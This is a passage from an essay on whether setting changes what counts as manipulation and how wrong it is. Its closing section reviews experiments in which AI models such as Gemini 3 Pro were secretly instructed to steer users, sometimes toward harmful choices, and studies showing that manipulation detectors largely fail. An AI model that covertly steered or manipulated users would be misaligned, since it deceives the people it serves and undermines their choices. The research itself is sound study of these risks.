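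Habit is another possible cause. In experiments that the psychologist Daniel Effron published in 2022, people rated misdeeds as somewhat less unethical when they had read about them before. The effect of a lifetime of advertising is harder to measure. The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe (2024), in *Brief Changes to the Situation Don't Have Much Impact on Judgments*, observes that psychologists usually fail to change people's judgements by altering their emotions or surroundings for a few minutes, but he thinks it plausible that emotions felt over twenty years can shape how a person thinks. If so, an experiment in which an afternoon of advertisements didn't change people's standards would not show that decades of advertising had no effect on them.

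However, getting used to something can be reasonable when it comes from understanding it better. A tourist may be outraged when a rug seller asks for four times what the rug is worth, then stop minding once she learns that everyone in the market haggles. It would be a mistake if she had merely stopped noticing that she was overpaying.

Finally, people go easy on influence that serves a cause they support, as Tannenbaum and colleagues found with nudges.

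### What people may be noticing

None of these errors shows that people are wrong to judge two particular settings differently, because settings really do differ. A therapy client has told her therapist what she is ashamed of, may be unwell, and trusts the therapist to act in her interest, whereas the shopkeeper knows only that a customer is looking at a scarf. People can see without having read any philosophy that this gives the therapist more power to hurt the client and more of a duty not to. People who have been in therapy may also know things that a theorist doesn't, such as whether clients expect to hear about the therapist's book.

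A difference in people's judgements can often be interpreted as either evidence or error. The participants in Niker and colleagues' experiments thought an influence was less manipulative if it came from someone who shared their worldview. This may be favouritism towards their own side. But a person with the same values is also more likely to steer them towards something they would want, so they may have been responding sensibly to a smaller risk. To tell which, researchers could describe someone who shares the target's worldview but is plainly acting for private gain. If participants were responding to the risk, they should stop being lenient.

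Agreement between different groups is some evidence that people are not just repeating local prejudices. In Osman's surveys, answers hardly varied with country, age or education, but those answers were about freedom and awareness, not wrongness. Agreement also counts for much less if people did not form their opinions independently. People in 27 countries who all grew up with television commercials could share a mistake about them for the same reason.

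### How steady people's judgements are

Early research in experimental philosophy suggested that judgements about cases shift with things that shouldn't matter, such as the smell of the room. If judgements about manipulation were that unsteady, a difference between settings might not appear again when a study was repeated. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reviews later studies and finds that judgements are much steadier. For example, 51 studies with 5,102 participants tested whether disgust at something irrelevant, such as a filthy desk, makes moral judgements harsher. Together they showed a small effect, which vanished when researchers corrected for the tendency to publish only positive results. One study of 57 people had found a large effect from a disgustingly bitter drink, but a repetition with 1,137 people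 found practically none.

Knobe also argues that different groups of people judge cases in similar ways. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) accuse Knobe of cherry-picking 30 studies for an earlier version of this argument and largely ignoring a much longer list that reports differences. That list covers 90 studies with more than 75,000 participants, according to *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, a Daily Nous blog post announcing their reply. Knobe answers in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that even those studies show striking similarities, although the differences are statistically significant.

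Stich and Machery's list gives this answer some support. It includes one study of 8,778 people because the study found a gender difference, but according to its title, moral judgements are robust across gender, education, politics and religion. With so many participants, a very small difference can be statistically significant. The list also includes many differences in judgement between people with different personalities, which Knobe accepts are real. The two sides therefore disagree less about the data than about how large a difference has to be before philosophers should worry.

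Similarly, Knobe accepts that the order in which people read cases affects their judgements about diverting the boxcar, but points out that the effect is much weaker, or absent, in dilemmas that look very similar. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's own study, the average rating for pushing someone into the boxcar's path moved by only 0.3 points. Critics are not reassured because, as Sytsma and colleagues explain, if some judgements are unsteady and nobody can tell which without testing them, a philosopher who relies on an untested one is taking a risk.

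Knobe speculates that a culture may have more influence on questions its members openly discuss, such as what people owe their families, than on puzzles that only philosophers discuss, such as those about runaway boxcars. People often argue about advertising, courtship and political campaigns. If Knobe's guess is right, their judgements about manipulation may vary more between cultures than their judgements about the philosophers' puzzles.

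But steady judgements can still be wrong. In one of the studies Knobe reanalysed, 47% of participants thought people could have free will in a universe where everything is fully determined by what came before, and 53% thought they could not. The split was about the same in every region of the world. If the question has one right answer, about half of the participants in each region were wrong.

An error can persist after people have recognised it. In one experiment, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. They tended to prefer saving 200 for certain to a gamble on saving everyone, but their preference reversed when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, admits to feeling the pull of both answers while knowing that they cannot both be right, and compares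 this to a visual illusion that persists after one knows it is an illusion.

Judgements about manipulation in different settings could be inconsistent in the same way. Someone might think that it is fine for an advertisement to play on a parent's guilt, that it is wrong for a friend to do so, and that there is no important difference between the two. Even if she held all three opinions for life, at least one would be false. To tell which, one has to find out whether the advertisement and the friend differ in an important way, and repeating the survey every year would not show that.

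### Adjusting principles and judgements together

In the method of reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), judgements about cases count as evidence but can be revised. The method begins with considered judgements, which people make calmly, confidently and without standing to gain from the answer. One then looks for principles that fit these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, one revises whichever seems less credible in light of everything else, and continues until the principles and judgements fit together.

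Suppose someone believes that a guilt trip is equally wrong in every setting, but also judges that it is worse from a therapist than from a shopkeeper. Because of that judgement, she might replace her principle with another, that manipulation is worse when it exploits trust. This implies that a guilt trip is also worse from a shopkeeper who has served the same customer for thirty years than from one the customer has just met. If she had never distinguished between shopkeepers, the new principle may lead her to do so.

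Rawls's method is a reasonable middle position between deferring to surveys and ignoring them, but its weakness is that the users in Klenk's thought experiment could also reach reflective equilibrium. They are calm and confident, and they could easily find principles that fit their belief that covert influence is just persuasion. Defenders of the method usually reply that the equilibrium should be wide, meaning it should also account for rival theories and relevant facts. One such fact is that the system gave the users this belief. Learning this would normally give them a reason to doubt the belief, but the system might also have led them not to mind where it came from. In that case, people the system had not influenced would have to correct them.

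### Questions to ask about a difference

These arguments suggest four questions to ask when people judge manipulation differently in two settings:

1. Does the difference follow a morally relevant feature, such as consent or trust? If it does, it should shrink when researchers make that feature the same in both settings.
2. Does it survive information and reflection? A brief pause is probably not enough. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half their participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait at least fifteen seconds, but the order of the cases affected them as much as before.
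3. Do the people influenced and third parties agree? Targets know more about what they expected and agreed to, but they may underestimate how much the influence affects them.
4. Could the influence itself have produced the judgement? If so, the judgement may still be true, but people would probably hold it even if it were false, so it is weak evidence.

The answers can conflict, so they have to be weighed against each other. They are most useful when the question compares two settings, because people may be right that manipulation is worse in one than in the other even if they misjudge how serious it is in each.

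Klenk mentions that people often don't consider the manipulation in some advertising deeply problematic, and takes this to support the view that manipulation can be permissible. Most people would probably tolerate a car commercial that trades on youth and sex appeal, but they would be annoyed with a friend who sold them a car the same way. The friend betrays their trust, while the manufacturer has little trust to betray, which supports the judgement that the friend behaves worse. It doesn't show that the commercial is harmless. Consent doesn't show this either, because few people agree to see a billboard.

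People might tolerate the commercial less if they knew more about its effects. A viewer who thinks she ignores commercials might feel differently if she learned that this one had raised sales mainly among people who thought the same. People may also be less tolerant of advertising aimed at others. Parents who laugh at car commercials often object to toy commercials aimed at their children, perhaps because they find it easier to believe that advertising works on someone else. And advertising could well have produced the tolerance, since people see it from early childhood and companies have every reason to present it as entertainment. So while people may be right that the friend is worse, their tolerance of the commercial is poor evidence that nothing is wrong with it.

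People's tolerance of bluffing in poker is much better evidence that context affects how serious manipulation is. The tolerance follows features that matter, because everyone at the table chose to play and may bluff in return. It disappears when those features are missing. The same players would object if someone bluffed a child who did not know the rules, or used a poker face to borrow money from them the next morning. Learning more about bluffing does not weaken the tolerance either, since people who read books about it get better at it without becoming more indignant.

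Losers and onlookers also agree that bluffing is innocent. The losers' agreement is particularly good evidence because they could gain from complaining, and they do complain about marked cards. A bluff works by giving an opponent a false belief about a hand of cards, not by changing anyone's opinion of bluffing. Regular players may have grown used to being tricked, but beginners usually accept bluffing as soon as someone explains the rules. All this supports the judgement that bluffing is innocent, although it leaves open whether a bluff is innocent manipulation or not manipulation at all.

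The answers could change within a single game. Suppose the player has grown fond of the starving villager over forty hours of the role-playing game, and he then asks her to buy him bread with real money. She agreed to let a story play on her feelings, but probably not to let it sell her things. If she says that paying is part of the fun, her answer is less convincing than the poker player's, because those forty hours of play may have led her to think so.

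## Whether one criterion of manipulation can serve every setting

Bluffing a friend at poker isn't wrong, but using the same poker face to sell that friend a damaged car is. If this difference is real and not a mistake in people's judgement, philosophers can explain it in two ways. They can say that both people manipulate the friend but only the car seller does so wrongly, which makes the setting relevant only to the evaluation question. Or they can say that bluffing at poker isn't manipulation, which makes the setting part of the definition.

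Both accounts condemn the seller and excuse the player, but the choice between them still matters. A researcher who wants to know how often people manipulate each other has to decide whether to count bluffs. If bluffing is manipulation, and manipulation is presumptively wrong, someone also has to explain why the bluff is innocent. If bluffing isn't manipulation, no explanation is needed, and people may be slower to object when a player invents a nastier trick.

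### The case for a single criterion

The easiest way to make a definition cover every setting is to join several criteria with "or". Klenk discusses a 2021 paper on AI language agents by Kenton and colleagues, who count an influence as manipulation if it bypasses rationality, involves trickery or applies pressure. They chose a broad definition for safety, since designers who look for more kinds of influence will miss fewer of them, but they admit it may be too broad.

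Klenk thinks that a definition joining several criteria with "or" is too broad, because each criterion brings its own false positives. If bypassing reason were enough, for instance, ordinary testimony would count as manipulation. One can avoid this by treating the criteria as marks of a family resemblance, none of them sufficient alone, but Klenk's other objections would remain. Such a definition leaves unclear what, if anything, the forms of manipulation have in common. And if acts count as manipulation for different reasons, they may call for different responses, whereas regulators usually want one response to all of them. Klenk and Jongepier add that if manipulative acts share no element, there cannot be a single moral reason against all of them.

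These are good reasons to hope for a common element, but they don't show that there is one. "Arthritis" covers many conditions with different causes, and doctors manage by saying which one they mean. Regulators could likewise have one rule about false claims and another about subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

Allen Wood's argument for a single criterion is that we should describe an influence before we judge it. In a 2014 essay quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wood says that in moral argument we should point to facts that give us reasons to condemn or approve of something, and that words like "manipulation" are more useful when they refer to such facts. He contrasts this with "murder", defined as wrongful homicide. Calling a killing murder cannot explain why it was wrong, because the word already means that it was. Klenk and Jongepier apply this to someone who asks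 what is wrong with social media and is told that it is manipulative. The answer explains something only if "manipulative" describes how social media influences people. Wood also thinks manipulation can deserve praise, as when a politician skilfully silences a heckler instead of having security remove him.

Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, had already applied this method to a related concept. Wood defines exploiting people as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which is not wrong by definition. He separately explains that we usually object to exploitation because we think it shameful to do and degrading to suffer. Zimmerman (2002), in *Taking liberties*, warns against building moral rights and wrongs into the definition of coercion. One danger is that if coercion means threatening to violate someone's rights, a landlord who is sure of his right to evict can deny that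 he coerced his tenant. The argument may then end before anyone has described how the threat affected her.

Wood's order, in which we describe influence before we judge it, is hard to follow completely. Under the trickery criterion, a father who makes his daughter feel guilty manipulates her only if she doesn't deserve the guilt, and whether she deserves it is a moral question. But that question concerns what she did, such as whether she embezzled money, not whether he wrongs her by bringing it up. So we can still describe his influence before we judge it.

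A definition that follows local custom also can't be used to criticise that custom. Suppose manipulation were influence that departs from normal practice in a trade. The first funeral director in a town to hint that a plain coffin shows too little love would be manipulating the bereaved. Once every other director had copied the hint, none of them would be manipulating anyone, even though their customers would hear exactly what the first customer heard. Cohen's cluster account has less of this problem because departure from what people expect is only one of several features it considers. Even on that account, though, the hint would become somewhat less manipulative just by spreading.

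### What a setting can contribute

A single criterion can give different results in different settings. Speeding always means exceeding the limit, but driving at 50 miles an hour is speeding outside a school and not on a motorway. Sunstein has proposed a similar kind of definition for manipulation, on which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Barnhill points out that how much engagement is sufficient depends on the situation. A joke doesn't engage much reflection, but nobody needs to deliberate about whether to laugh. Choosing a president needs more thought, though people disagree about how much, and campaign speeches often appeal to hope or fear.

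Roles also matter to the indifference criterion, because they affect what counts as revealing a reason. A learner knows that climbing instructors shout "Don't move!" when there is danger, so an instructor's shout reveals a reason to stay still. The same shout from a stranger in a shoe shop would reveal very little.

The best-known theory that makes norms relative to settings concerns privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that different social goods, such as medical care and political office, should be distributed by different standards. Nissenbaum argued that personal information should likewise flow according to the norms of its setting. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five parameters of these norms: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is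 about, the type of information, and the condition under which it is passed on, such as confidentiality, called the transmission principle.

For example, a patient tells her doctor in confidence that she is pregnant. The doctor may tell the midwife who will look after her, but not her employer. The information is the same in both cases, but whether the doctor may share it depends on who is telling whom, and on what terms, so classifying it as private or public cannot explain the difference.

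One could describe norms of influence in the same way, by specifying the influencer, the target, the aim, the method and the conditions. A rowing coach may shout at an exhausted crew in the last two hundred metres of a race, because the rowers joined the squad to be pushed. If the coach shouts at them the same way to sell raffle tickets, the change of aim alone breaks the norm. Specifying all five elements is more precise than saying that shouting is acceptable in sport.

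Nissenbaum (2013) considers the objection that entrenched norms may be bad, and replies that ideal norms promote the values and purposes of the setting. On the theory, a norm's legitimacy also depends on the interests of the people it affects and on broader ethical and political principles. Suppose everyone in a village expects the doctor to tell husbands whatever their wives say in the consulting room. This norm fails these tests because it puts the husbands' curiosity above the wives' interests. It also defeats the purpose of medicine, because women who expect the doctor to talk will stay away.

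This is a good reply, but it depends on knowing what a setting is for. A funeral director might say the trade exists to sell funerals, while a customer might say it exists to help people bury their dead. The reply also creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to define manipulation in the same way. If manipulation is influence that breaks the norms a setting actually has, the hint about the coffin stops being manipulation once every funeral director uses it. If it is influence that breaks the norms a setting ought to have, the hint still counts, but only because we have already decided that it is objectionable. Calling it manipulation then adds nothing to the objection, which is Wood's complaint about moralised definitions.

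Nissenbaum's work avoids the dilemma. Nissenbaum (2007) presents contextual integrity as a normative model for evaluating flows of information, not as a full definition of privacy. With Susser and Roessler, Nissenbaum defines manipulation as hidden influence, whatever the setting. One can combine the two by using a setting's norms to judge when manipulation is wrong. Whether something is manipulation would still depend on facts about the setting, such as what people know and how they will understand a remark, but not on its norms.

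Custom can change these facts. If every customer knew that the hint about the coffin was a sales line, it would mislead nobody, and by the trickery criterion it would no longer succeed as manipulation. But if funeral directors keep using the hint because it sells expensive coffins, some of the bereaved presumably still believe it. So a practice that everyone in the trade accepts can still count as manipulation under a criterion based on what people understand.

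### Doing without a general definition

Barnhill doubts that we need to settle what really counts as manipulation to do the practical ethics of online influence. In a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), a collection edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Barnhill considers Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which built a database of voters who might support him and contacted them about his positions on the issues they cared about most. Suppose everything the campaign told them was true. On one older account, psychological manipulation works on mental processes other than understanding, so the campaign did not psychologically manipulate these voters. Under Sunstein's definition, whether it manipulated them depends on whether people who have thought about only some of a candidate's policies have reflected enough. Under the trickery criterion, the answer depends on how broadly informed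 a voter should be.

Barnhill thinks philosophers are unlikely to agree on the best definition of manipulation, so if they each apply their own to public controversies, they may cause more confusion than they remove. Agreement would not help much either. People who worry about an influence need to know whether it is objectionable, in what way, and who should do what about it, and calling it "manipulation" does not settle any of these questions.

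A strict definition of manipulation could even do harm. If everyone agreed that manipulation had to be hidden, a political advertisement that openly stirs up racial fear would not qualify, and officials looking for manipulation might ignore it or treat it as a lesser problem. People who had called the advertisement manipulative would have used the wrong word, but they would still have been right to complain.

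Barnhill would rather ask which feature of the influence made people complain. The influence might be false or covert, play on a weakness, or discourage reflection where the situation calls for it. One can then ask whether that feature is objectionable given the relationship between the people involved. Some complaints are not about individual targets. If thousands of fake accounts make a candidate look popular, the worry may be that they distort public opinion as a whole, and criteria for one person manipulating another were not designed for this.

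The difficulty is that Barnhill's questions come largely from the definitions they are meant to replace. We know to ask about covertness because some philosophers thought it was essential to manipulation. Barnhill accepts this and values the definitions as a source of questions, so the proposal is better read as advice on how to use philosophical theories than as a reason to stop working on them.

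Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, has a different reason for doing without a definition. Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right of the target. If so, we can ask directly whether a tactic infringes such a right, without deciding whether it is manipulation. The setting would matter because people's rights differ between settings. A patient, for example, may have a right to a doctor's undivided loyalty that a customer does not have to a shop's.

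Parmer doubts that appealing to rights makes the problem any easier. Philosophers disagree about rights at least as much as about manipulation, and one of those rights may be a right not to be manipulated. We would probably have to work out what manipulation is before we could tell whether such a right exists.

Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but that a general legal right risks being too vague and too broad. Under such a right, a shop assistant could hardly know in advance which compliments were illegal. He suggests starting with a ban on the most egregious practices, especially those that resemble theft, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. An approximate definition is enough to identify these practices.

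This shows that legislators can begin without an exact definition, not that one is impossible. They may need a better definition later, because a list of banned practices covers only the tricks that somebody has already noticed, and whoever adds to it needs some idea of what the items have in common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* handles the uncertainty differently, concentrating on harmful manipulation but also covering persuasion that some people would consider neutral or beneficial. That breadth is sensible in a survey of evidence, where including too much does little damage, but a law that broad would punish innocent people.

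### What makes a definition a good one

Klenk's narrow standard requires a definition of manipulation to capture all the cases and nothing else, whether or not regulators find it useful. His broad standard also counts the moral and practical effects of using the definition. The hidden influence criterion is fairly easy to apply, which counts in its favour by the broad standard. But it also implies that people who notice a trick are no longer being manipulated, so it may encourage companies and governments to train victims to be more alert when they should be stopping the perpetrators. Klenk treats this as a moral reason to prefer another definition, even if the criterion could be made to fit all the cases.

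The broad standard comes from work on conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 and excluded Pluto, they wanted a category that would remain useful as they discovered more objects like Pluto, not a description of how people used the word. According to Jongepier and Klenk, Pepp and colleagues make a similar proposal about manipulation. They ask what purpose the concept serves and suggest that we might speak as if machines could manipulate us, even if it isn't literally true.

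Conceptual engineers could decide in the same way whether bluffing is manipulation. A website for card players might exclude bluffs from its definition to avoid complaints from players who lost to them. A psychologist studying how people create false beliefs in one another would include them. Both would have good reasons, but "manipulation" would have two meanings, and the psychologist's findings about how common it is would not apply to the website.

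The broad standard also raises the question of whose purposes count. An advertisers' association could argue, perhaps correctly, that a broad definition would lead to job losses, but this seems a poor reason to say that a misleading advertisement does not manipulate anyone. Klenk considers it unresolved how far a definition's effects should outweigh its accuracy.

Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, offers a compromise based on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of interpretation. An interpretation of *Hamlet* must first fit the play, which rules out the claim that the play is about fishing. Among the interpretations that fit, the best is the one that makes the most sense of the play. Likewise, a definition of manipulation must first fit how people use the word, which rules out any definition that covers reasoned persuasion or covers only guilt. The best of the remaining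 definitions is the one that makes the most sense of that usage. The advertisers' definition would fail at the first step if it excluded things that almost everyone calls manipulation.

Surveys can help under either standard, but researchers have to ask different questions for each. Under the narrow standard, surveys are evidence of which cases the word "manipulation" covers, so researchers should ask whether an influence is manipulation, not how bad it is. If most people said that making someone feel undeserved guilt is manipulation in therapy and in a shop, but not in a card game, this would be some evidence that the definition should include the setting.

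Niker and colleagues' participants rated a like-minded friend's influence less manipulative than an acquaintance's. The relationship may have mattered in itself, or participants may have assumed different facts about the cases, such as that the friend meant well. If they did assume that, a criterion that looks only at the influencer's aims could explain the result, which would then be weak evidence against using one criterion in every setting. Klenk concludes that surveys provide reference points for a theory but do not settle which definition is right.

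Under the broad standard, it would be more useful to study what people do with a definition. Researchers could give the same hundred complaints to two groups of complaint handlers, one using the hidden influence criterion and the other the indifference criterion, and compare how often handlers within each group agreed and how many costly tricks they missed. The study could show that a definition philosophers admire is useless in practice. But if one group was more consistent and the other missed fewer tricks, the study could not show which mattered more.

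### The same false message in four settings

People can use the false claim "only two left" to get others to act in different settings. An online shop might show it beside a coat. A player in a trading game that allows lying might say it about the wool cards in her hand to get a better price. A clinic's booking system might show it beside blood pressure appointments, because patients who put off booking often never book. A food bank might put it in an email about its food parcels.

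| Criterion | Shop | Board game | Medical booking | Charity appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Bypassing reason | Only if haste prevents thought | No | Only if haste prevents thought | Only if haste prevents thought |
| Trickery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure | Slight | Slight | Strong | Moderate |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the hidden influence criterion, the verdict changes in the game because the other players know that people lie about their cards, even if they can't tell whether a particular claim is a lie. The verdict depends on what the players know, so the influence would be hidden from a newcomer at the same table if nobody had told him that the rules allow lying.

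A shopper who buys the coat today because she thinks it may sell out is reasoning well from a false premise. The message bypasses her reason only if it makes her too anxious to think. In the game, players have time to consider whether to believe each other, and doing so is much of the fun. A game with a ten-second timer might be judged differently.

Strictly speaking, none of the four messages is pressure, because nobody actually makes the targets worse off for waiting. The table uses a looser reading, which also counts messages that only make people think they will be worse off if they wait. The verdicts then depend on what the targets think is at stake: a coat, a few points, a check that might prevent a stroke, or another family's dinner. These stakes often vary with the setting, but not always. A pharmacy that claimed to have only two inhalers left would put more pressure on people than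 a clinic that claimed to have only two appointments left for ear wax.

By the trickery criterion, the message is manipulative in every setting, because it is always meant to create a false belief. The indifference criterion gives the same result, even for the clinic, which cares about its patients' health. The clinic chose the false number of appointments because it works, and the number doesn't show patients why a blood pressure check is worth having. If the numbers were true, the indifference criterion might classify the settings differently. A clinic that displayed the real number to help patients plan would not be manipulating them, but a shop that displayed the real number purely to sell more coats would be.

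So each criterion can stay the same in all four settings, and its verdict changes only when the facts of the case change. Someone who wants the setting in the definition may still object to the two "yes" verdicts for the game, because the players would not normally say they had been manipulated. One could add an exception for people who have agreed to be tricked, which would not be circular because whether they agreed is a matter of fact. But the exception would also cover a patient who knows she puts things off and asks the clinic to trick her into booking. It seems more natural to say that the clinic manipulates her and that her request makes this acceptable.

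Even if all four messages are manipulation, some may be much more wrong than others. The player has done nothing wrong, because the other players are allowed to lie too. The clinic can point to the strokes it prevents, but it should first find out whether an honest reminder works as well. Patients who discover the lie may also not believe the clinic when it tells them that a test result is urgent. The food bank serves people in real need, but its message may divert money from another food bank whose shelves really are empty. The shop's only justification is that it sold more coats.

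## Experiments on AI influence in different settings

Researchers can measure three things about an AI system's influence: how often it uses manipulative tactics, how much it changes what people believe or choose, and how people judge it. A shop's chatbot might falsely tell every customer that only two coats are left, yet sell no extra coats and receive no complaints from customers who never learn that the claim is false. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover all three measurements in several settings, but seldom in the same study.

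### The same model on policy, money and health

The largest of these experiments, by Google DeepMind, involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In their view, it always does "process harm", even when it persuades nobody, because it fails to respect the target's deliberation. It does "outcome harm" only if it changes the target's beliefs or behaviour for the worse. Cohen would reject the first claim, since a parent who flatters a child into getting dressed seems to do no harm. The distinction is useful whoever is right, because it lets researchers count tactics and effects separately.

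Each participant considered one of three subjects. Some gave their opinion of a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or said which of two invented health supplements they preferred. Everyone answered on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then answered again. About a third learned from cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the AI model Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to promote one side. It was also instructed to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or invent facts in the other half.

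The table shows what percentage of the people who began on the opposite side had switched by the end.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, compared with the cards. When it used manipulative tactics, the odds of switching (the number who switched divided by the number who did not) were 3.4 times as high as with the cards in finance, 2.1 times in public policy and 1.4 times in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in one of these subjects don't reliably predict results in the others, so developers should test a model in each area where people are likely to use it.

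However, the ranking depends on the comparison. The AI that used manipulative tactics changed more minds about health than about public policy. Health comes last partly because the health cards were so persuasive. They contained reviews from supposed users, which Akbulut and colleagues accept people may have found more convincing than the summaries of analysts' views on the finance cards.

The last two columns show more clearly what the instruction to manipulate added. It raised the share who switched by 14 percentage points in health, but by only about 3 in finance and public policy, where the difference was not statistically significant. Manipulative tactics, as distinct from AI advocacy in general, may therefore matter most in health. This is uncertain, though, because people in the health conversations rated the model without the extra instruction as less knowledgeable (2.8 out of 5,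 against 3.3), so it may simply have been a weaker advocate.

Participants could also act on their views. In finance, 62% of those who interacted with the more manipulative AI staked a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In public policy, 15% gave up some of their bonus to a campaign, compared with 12%, and in health, 11% did so for a trial of a supplement, compared with 10%. The differences in public policy and health were not reliable. These acts are hardly comparable, because an investor might double the money, while a donor could only lose it. Signing a petition cost nothing, and the AI had a reliable effect on willingness to sign, at 40% compared with 34%. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour.

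The results also differed between countries, mostly between India and the other two. On public policy and health, for example, people in India were less likely to become more convinced of a view they already held, but more likely to sign, spend or ask for advice. These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions rather than how strongly AI influences them.

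The researchers could not ethically cause real harm, so they invented the funds, supplements and campaigns, and told participants so afterwards. They treat small effects in this harmless version as a sign of possible larger ones, but acknowledge that an online experiment is far removed from real life. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. People may give in more easily when the money is imaginary, but a manipulator also has less fear to exploit when someone is choosing a supplement for a study than when they are deciding whether to have chemotherapy. The experiments also did not cover companionship, romance or mental health, where users may be much more attached to the system.

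### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the conversations about public policy. A second AI model checked each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and maligning other groups. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet these two versions of the model did not differ reliably in their effects on policy opinions or actions.

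People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on their sources of information. Appeals to guilt may backfire, or the model may have turned to them when someone was already resisting. The researchers did not assign tactics at random, so they cannot tell these explanations apart. They also did not correct for the large number of correlations they tested, so a few may be due to chance.

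In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask an AI for everyday advice about money, health, careers, privacy or relationships. In some conversations the AI had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. The researchers then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation. Most of the scores were almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs had changed, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the AI had been, which had a weak correlation of 0.14.

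Erratic answers can explain at most part of the detectors' failure to predict who would be persuaded. When Shen and colleagues gave language models the same conversations and each person's starting opinion, the models' predictions of the change in opinion correlated with the actual change at about 0.4. The conversations therefore contained information about who would be persuaded that the detectors missed.

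The detectors may also be poor at finding manipulation. The AI judge in the Google DeepMind experiment correctly classified 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had two people label the tactics in a hundred replies from a manipulative agent. The two labellers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. If researchers can't reliably recognise a tactic, they will underestimate how closely it is related to anything else.

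Which influences count as manipulation also depends on the criterion. A model that presents honest arguments for the steady fund, while concealing its instructions to promote that fund, may use none of the eight tactics. By the hidden influence criterion, it could still be manipulating people in every reply, because they do not know that it is steering them. By Klenk's indifference criterion, the answer depends on whether it chose the arguments to help people see the reasons or only to persuade them. The 8.8% figure therefore measures how often certain tactics appeared, and someone who accepts either criterion might say that manipulation was far more common.

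Measured rates of manipulation also depend on the kind of test. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with an AI playing their part, the share of the model's replies that used manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5%. A developer who tested only on simulated users would have concluded that the model manipulated people more than twice as often as it actually did.

### Financial and emotional decisions

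In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants either financial scenarios, such as choosing a product, or emotional ones, such as dealing with a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that made the buyer dependent on it or a self-blaming response. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. The neutral agent tried to help them. The manipulative agent secretly aimed to steer them towards a harmful option, and the third agent had the same kind of hidden aim plus a list of psychological strategies.

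The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option and how many of them mentioned, without being asked, that the agent seemed to have an ulterior motive.

| Agent | Harmful switch, financial | Harmful switch, emotional | Noticed motive, financial | Noticed motive, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

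(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures. The effect size it reports fits the figures in the table.)

In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the manipulative agent raised the rate of switching to a harmful option by about 33 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 30 in the emotional ones, and the standardised effect was the same in both. They conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions, where participants switched to a harmful option in 49.4% of all cases, compared with 32.2% in emotional ones. But those totals include people who talked to the neutral agent, who also made more harmful choices in the financial scenarios than in the emotional ones. The scenarios may just have differed in difficulty. It is probably easier to see that self-blame is a bad way to handle a quarrel than that a cheap subscription is a bad deal.

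The psychological strategies did not increase harmful switching. They may have made the manipulation more obvious, since in the financial scenarios more than twice as many people mentioned an ulterior motive. In the emotional scenarios, the differences between the agents were too small to be reliable. Most people described even the manipulative agents as helpful, but nobody asked them about motives, so some may have been suspicious without saying so.

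The agent with strategies also behaved differently in the two settings. It used guilt in 5.1% of its replies about emotional decisions and 2.4% of those about money, where it was more likely to invent urgency. Letting the agent choose its tactics is realistic and shows what users can expect in each setting, but it can't show whether the same guilt trip would work better on someone choosing a phone than on someone who has fallen out with a sister. Osman's surveys had a similar problem, because the examples from therapy involved hypnosis and those from marketing did not.

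### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

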